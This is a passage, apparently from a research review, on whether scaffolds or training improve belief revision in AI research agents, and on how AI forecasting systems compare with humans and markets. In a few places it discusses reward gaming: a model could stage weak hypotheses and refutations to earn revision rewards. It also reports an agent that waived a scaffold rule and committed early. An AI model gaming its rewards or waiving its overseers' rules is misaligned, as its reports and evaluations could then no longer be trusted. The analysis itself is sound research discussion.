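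Giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate at predicting the properties of materials. When the agent had to identify compounds or ions or plan syntheses, early steps didn't help, and it succeeded more often only when it received nearly the whole run.

Near-complete successful trajectories were the only ones that helped on the harder tasks, but a reader of the abstract would probably conclude that they didn't help. It says that the faulty reasoning patterns persist "even when agents receive near-complete successful reasoning trajectories as context". The patterns could have persisted despite the improvement, because an agent can succeed more often while reasoning just as badly. But the results reported for this experiment are success rates, and showing that the patterns persisted would require graphs of the new runs.

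The success rates are hard to interpret. A run that is one step from the end often contains the answer, so finishing it is weak evidence of reasoning. The early steps of an investigation are often obvious, such as requesting a spectrum, and the agent would probably have taken them anyway. We therefore learn little from supplying them about a scaffold that enforces a test or a revision later on.

Failed runs provide better evidence that agents tend to be stubborn. When agents identifying compounds or ions received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate dropped to 12% or less, so they rarely abandoned a mistaken line of reasoning. When agents were predicting material properties, the rate stayed at 40% or above. At least for the ions, stubbornness may not explain the whole drop, because replaying a failed run uses up some of the limited solution the agent has to test.

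The study also reports that reliability falls quickly over repeated attempts. In the hypothesis-driven tasks, the chance that four attempts would all succeed was below 10%. This is less informative than it seems, because any agent that succeeds 56% of the time or less would fall below 10% if its attempts were independent (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.098).

### Different scaffolds around one model

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source coding agents on 300 real software issues. All five used GPT-4o, but their scaffolds had different prompts, workflows and tools. The best agent solved 147 issues, at least one of the five solved 184, and all five solved only 52. Hao and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of what looks like a limit of the model comes from the scaffold.

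The combined total is weak evidence for this, because repeated runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues in total than any one run. Suppose a scaffold always solves 48 of the issues, has an even chance of solving each of another 140, and never solves the rest. Each run would solve about 118. Five runs would together solve about 184, including about 52 that every run solves. These numbers are almost exactly the published figures for five different scaffolds.

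The individual totals are harder to explain by luck. The four weaker agents solved between 102 and 119 issues, and the best solved 147. In the example, chance alone would seldom move a run more than about 12 issues from its average of 118. The scaffold therefore seems to have made a real difference of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points with the same underlying model. That is much more than the 1.5% of variance would suggest, although the tasks were different and solving a software issue isn't the same as revising a belief.

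Hao and colleagues also describe a failure much closer to scientific reasoning. In data science tasks, agents often judged a predictive model by its accuracy on the data used to train it, which exaggerates its performance on new data. The language model could set data aside for a proper test, but did so reliably only when a rule in the scaffold required it.

ReCreate, the system they built, finds such rules automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the traces of a weaker agent based on GPT-5 mini, looks for the causes of its failures, and rewrites its prompts, tools and workflow. Over 13 sets of tasks, the improved agent averaged 66.2%, compared with 59.3% for a simple prompt to reason step by step and 60.6% for the best competing method. On the machine learning tasks, its score rose from 34.3% to 42.9%. On the two sets of software issues, it beat the best competing method by less than 2 percentage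 points.

These gains depended on a strong model to design the scaffold. When GPT-5 mini rewrote its own scaffold, the result did no better than human-designed scaffolds in most domains. Because Hao and colleagues measured task success, their results don't show whether the agents became more willing to abandon a mistaken belief.

### Longer research projects

Newer agents with far more time have shown a related weakness. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was how to control the persona a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in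 OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work on that paper's question as if for a leading conference. Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. They also changed their minds in response to results. One ran a demanding comparison that overturned its main claim. The other noticed a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion, checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents diligently gave up attractive claims when the results went against them, unlike an agent that submits an answer it has just refuted.

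The agents had trouble judging how much a result should count. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests that could not settle them. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An agent that revises its beliefs too easily would look good in a graph that only records whether a refutation led to a revision.

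Feedback on the project as a whole had much less effect. The agents had a subagent review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

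Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in trial runs, so they added a rule to the scaffold that an agent could not start writing its paper during the first 48 hours. But the agent could start sooner if a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. This looks like the regress that advocates of training describe, since a rule that a language model can waive still depends on that model's judgment.

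To check whether OpenClaw was causing the failures, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Nearly all the same failures appeared. This makes it less likely that the fault lies in one particular scaffold, but the researchers changed the model and the scaffold together, and both scaffolds let the agent decide when it had done enough. The study is also small, with two papers and five runs, including the trials. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers.

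### Whether belief revision can be trained

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a belief should move. Suppose the agent in the NMR example is 90% sure of the isopropyl ester, so the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. If the ester were correct, errors in the simulation might produce such a large mismatch 2% of the time. If the ester were wrong, a mismatch might appear 90% of the time. Then:

new odds = 9 × (0.02 ÷ 0.90) = 0.2

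The agent's confidence should fall from 90% to about 17%. Simulation error is a possible explanation, as the agent said, but it doesn't justify submitting the same answer.

Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate a program that follows this rule. The models had to learn a user's preferences from a series of choices, for instance between flights. Before training, they improved much less with each new choice than the rule would allow. Fine-tuning them on the program's predictions improved their performance, and the gains carried over to other kinds of recommendation.

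This shows that training can improve how a model updates, at least when the evidence has a regular form and a program can calculate the right answer. A research agent also has to decide which test to run and notice which of many results matter. In a new field, nobody may know how likely a mismatch would be if the hypothesis were true. Training debate moderators to weigh conflicting evidence has similar limits, since that task supplies the evidence and has a known verdict.

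Ríos-García and colleagues propose training models with rewards for the process of inquiry. Their eight environments already provide tasks, tools and automatic scores, which developers could combine with rewards for good reasoning. They did not train any models, so they have not shown that this training would improve reasoning.

A reward based on their graphs would be risky. If a model earned points whenever the annotating model found a revision, it could learn to propose a weak hypothesis, refute it and replace it with the one it already preferred. Rewarding how the model responds to results that the researchers control would be safer. They could insert a result that contradicts a false hypothesis in some runs, insert a faulty measurement in others, and reward the model for changing its mind only when the evidence justifies it.

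Rewarding correct answers might be enough on tasks where ignoring the evidence tends to produce a wrong answer. For example, an agent that ignores the spectra will usually misidentify the compound, so ordinary reinforcement learning already penalises it. Researchers would have to compare rewarding answers with rewarding the process to learn whether the second adds anything.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

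To find out whether the scaffold or the model's disposition is the main cause, researchers need to vary each while holding the other fixed. Liu and colleagues outline part of such a test in their paper on epistemic actions. They would keep the task, the model and the prompt length the same, and change only which ways of gathering evidence are available. They would also compare an agent that is told to take a necessary action with one that only has the option. If the agent succeeds only when told, it can use the evidence but doesn't recognise when it needs it.

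The same approach would work for revision. One scaffold would be minimal, like ReAct. The other would enforce the rules of inquiry with ordinary code. It would reject a final answer until the agent had tested its hypothesis and recorded what each result implied. After a contradiction, it would require either a new hypothesis or a further test of whether the measurement was at fault. In the NMR example, the agent could not have dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error without checking the simulation. Researchers would run both scaffolds with an original model and with a copy trained to revise its beliefs:

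| Model | Scaffold | Success if the scaffold is the main cause | Success if the disposition is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Minimal | Low | Low |
| Original | Enforcing | High | Low |
| Trained to revise | Minimal | Low | High |
| Trained to revise | Enforcing | High | High |

If the model's disposition is the problem, the original model might run empty tests to satisfy the enforcing scaffold and still submit its first guess. If either change alone raises success a little and both together raise it a lot, the third camp would be right that each approach needs the other.

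The comparison needs two controls. The minimal scaffold should get as many calls to the model as the one that enforces rules, because extra attempts alone can raise success. Another copy of the model should train on the same tasks with rewards only for correct answers, to separate the benefit of learning to revise from the benefit of practice. All the final tests should use domains absent from training, with both genuine contradictions and faulty measurements inserted.

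An experiment would need about 390 independent runs in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real rise in success from 40% to 50%. That many runs would be impractical for six-day projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues, but affordable for short laboratory tasks, since Ríos-García and colleagues estimate that the main runs of their two commercial models cost about $7,500.

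## Forecasting, where both approaches face the same score

A forecasting question asks how likely an event is to happen by a certain date, such as whether xAI will release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. Answering well takes both evidence and calibration. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the price on a prediction market, where people bet on such events, soon implied a chance of 95–99%. Forecasters had to find this news to avoid giving too low a probability, and they then had to decide what probability it justified.

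Nobody knows the outcome when a real forecast is made, so a model can't have memorised it. Once the outcome is known, forecasts from a scaffold, a trained model or a person can all be scored the same way, using the Brier score. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

An early system by Halawi and colleagues (2024) used both retrieval and fine-tuning. It is now mainly of historical interest, because newer systems use stronger models that decide what to search for as they go.

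### A forecaster built around unchanged models

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that relies on scaffolding. It works in three stages:

1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each one searches, reads the results, searches again if it wants to, and gives a probability.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, looks for disagreements in the agents' reasoning and runs its own searches to settle them. If it is highly confident in its new forecast, the system uses that. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
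3. A formula moves the forecast away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues tested the parts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which draws its questions from prediction markets and from statistical series such as share prices:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three queries written in advance | 0.1174 |
| Agents choose their own searches, average of ten | 0.1140 |
| The same, but only one forecast | 0.1182 |
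| Average of ten, with supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten, with correction formula | 0.1076 |
| Full system | 0.1076 |

Search helped most, followed by the formula. The supervisor improved the uncorrected average slightly, but the full system scored the same as the corrected average without a supervisor, so these figures don't show that the supervisor adds anything once the formula is applied.

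Two simpler supervisors did worse than the plain average of the ten forecasts. One read the forecasts and wrote its own without searching, and it scored 0.1168 because it gave too much weight to outliers. The other had to pick the best of the ten and scored 0.1191. As in the experiments on models checking each other, a second opinion was more useful when it brought in new evidence.

The full system also did slightly better than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, but the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, and OpenAI's o3 model on its own scored 0.1221.

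### Moving forecasts away from 50%

The correction is a form of Platt scaling with no shift. It multiplies the log odds of every forecast by the square root of 3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 0.70 has log odds of ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81.

If the event happens, the question's Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.66. The change therefore improves the average score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. On ForecastBench, forecasts between 60% and 80% improved the most.

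The formula leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so the whole gain from 0.1140 to 0.1076 comes from better calibration. The gain depends somewhat on the questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted the scaling to Halawi and colleagues' older questions instead of using the fixed value, the score improved only to 0.1104, just over half the gain.

They attribute the excessive caution to the underlying models and suspect that training on human feedback caused it. But scaling also improved the superforecasters' median, and the best multiplier was 1.72, almost the same value. Combining forecasts may explain part of this. If ten people each know a different reason to expect an event, each may reasonably say 70%, although all the reasons together would justify a higher probability. The models' caution is therefore not necessarily a fault caused by training, and it doesn't contradict the overconfidence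 that other researchers found on factual questions.

### Leaked answers and market prices

Researchers often test forecasting systems on past events, because waiting for new ones is slow. The system should see only what was available on the forecast date, but search engines can leak the answer. Suppose the question is whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December 2024, and the system may use only news up to July. A harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" might return a page updated after the price passed $190. The date on a page often doesn't show when its text last changed.

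Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for such leaks and estimated that they affected about 1.65% of search results. Removing everything the model flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This check is weaker than it appears because the model missed nine of the 25 leaks found in a hand audit of 502 search records.

Their better evidence is a test on markets that were still open, 64 of which had closed by late August 2025. The system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, much worse than always saying 50%. The market price scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system was better than the market.

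Access to market prices is another complication, because a price already summarises what many informed people believe. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the results were:

| What the forecaster had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, no model | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
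| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

When the model was given the price but could not search, its forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. The price was good evidence, and the model's departures from it made the forecasts worse.

The price was harder to beat on a second set, which Alur and colleagues built from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each. The market scored 0.111 on this set and the system scored 0.126. A weighted combination of the two scored 0.106, so the system had some information that the price did not reflect.

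### Training on resolved questions

The alternative is to train the model on questions whose outcomes are known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 questions, rewarding it with the negative Brier score. On 1,265 new questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 and an ECE of 0.062. An earlier version trained on 10,000 questions had a Brier score of 0.199.

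Even this system had some scaffolding. It averaged seven forecasts, and *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the model received information collected in advance, so it did not learn how to search during training.

Unlike RLCR's reward, this one has no separate point for correctness, because the question already fixes the event and the model only supplies a probability. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a wrong answer, even under the log score, which *Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al., 2026) uses as its only reward.

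The weakness of training on outcomes is that each outcome is only weak evidence of the forecast's quality. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. An accurate forecast of 20% loses 0.04 points if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. An overconfident forecast of 5% loses 0.0025 or 0.90. The accurate forecast loses less on average (0.16 compared with 0.18), but the overconfident one gets the better reward four times out of five. The model therefore needs to train on many different questions before the difference in average loss becomes clear.

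Training repeatedly on the same questions makes this worse, because the best forecast for a question with a known outcome is 0% or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Turtel and colleagues' training improved Brier scores by 5–10%. It also warns that models trained this way can drift towards extreme forecasts, and suggests stopping training early.

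An outcome also reveals little about which searches or reasoning steps helped, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes. Market prices could provide more frequent targets, but a model trained on them would also learn the market's mistakes. *FutureWorld* instead trains the model on questions that are still open, letting it search and rewarding it once they resolve. This rules out leaked answers and could train evidence gathering and calibration together.

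### The standing against human forecasters

ForecastBench's organisers compare AI systems with superforecasters on a running leaderboard. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI systems would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, the institute was reporting, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, closely resembles Bridgewater's design. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

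This is weaker than a head-to-head result because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the newest systems answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has an interest here, since its business is superforecasting, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

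*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on the leaderboard with the market prices they had been given. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. None reliably beat it after adjusting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. On those questions, a program that copied the price would outrank almost every system on the leaderboard.

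The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means a tie. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

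On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* doesn't describe the bot's design, so the win isn't evidence for either scaffolding or training. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Points went to forecasts that were closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours bots, because they can update their forecasts at any hour.

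### Whether the model or the scaffold made the difference

Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use the same prompt with different models, and comparing other entrants with them gives a rough idea of how much scaffolding adds. One of these simple bots, based on OpenAI's o1, won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. Wilson and Bash concluded at the time that the model mattered most and that scaffolding brought marginal gains. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the simple bots reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined the results of several runs.

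Both scaffolding and the choice of model seem to matter. Metaculus said in its survey of the autumn 2025 tournament that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models, but the spring survey found that using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with success of any feature measured, at 0.42. The best of Metaculus's own bots used the older GPT-5.1, so newer models may explain part of its rivals' lead. However, this is only a correlation, and developers who pay for the newest model may be more careful in other ways.

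The published Brier scores don't show which approach is better either. Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 and Turtel and colleagues' trained model scored 0.190 (lower is better), but the two systems answered different questions, from different dates, with different underlying models. Some question sets are also easier than others. Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.15 on a set where 18.8% of the events happen, and 0.25 on a set where half of them do.

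One experiment does vary training and scaffolding on the same questions. Mantic, a British forecasting company, describes it in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026). Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion parameters, on about 10,000 questions, using the Brier score as the reward. One copy trained and forecast with the company's scaffold, which gathers research in advance and gives the model tools for building a probability distribution over when an event will happen. Another copy did without both. The test used a Metaculus tournament from 2025 and a logarithmic score on which 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100:

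| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the scaffold | below about 36 | below 38.6 |
| With the scaffold | 38.6 | 45.8 |

The untrained model with the scaffold beat the trained model without it, unsurprisingly, since training on old questions can't supply recent news. But training added about 7 points with the scaffold and only 3 without it, so the model seems to have learned more when it had good evidence. With both training and the scaffold, it scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the larger commercial models in the comparison. These results support the third camp's view that each approach needs the other.

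This is still only one experiment, run by a company that sells forecasts and published by the company whose training service it used. The scaffold combines research with forecasting tools, so we can't tell which of them made training more effective. The training questions also ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test tournament. The model may have learned from some of them about events it was later asked to predict, which would exaggerate the benefit of training. Repeating the experiment on questions that are still open would remove that doubt. The repeat should also test each trained copy with and without the scaffold, to show whether what the model learned in one setting carries over to the other.
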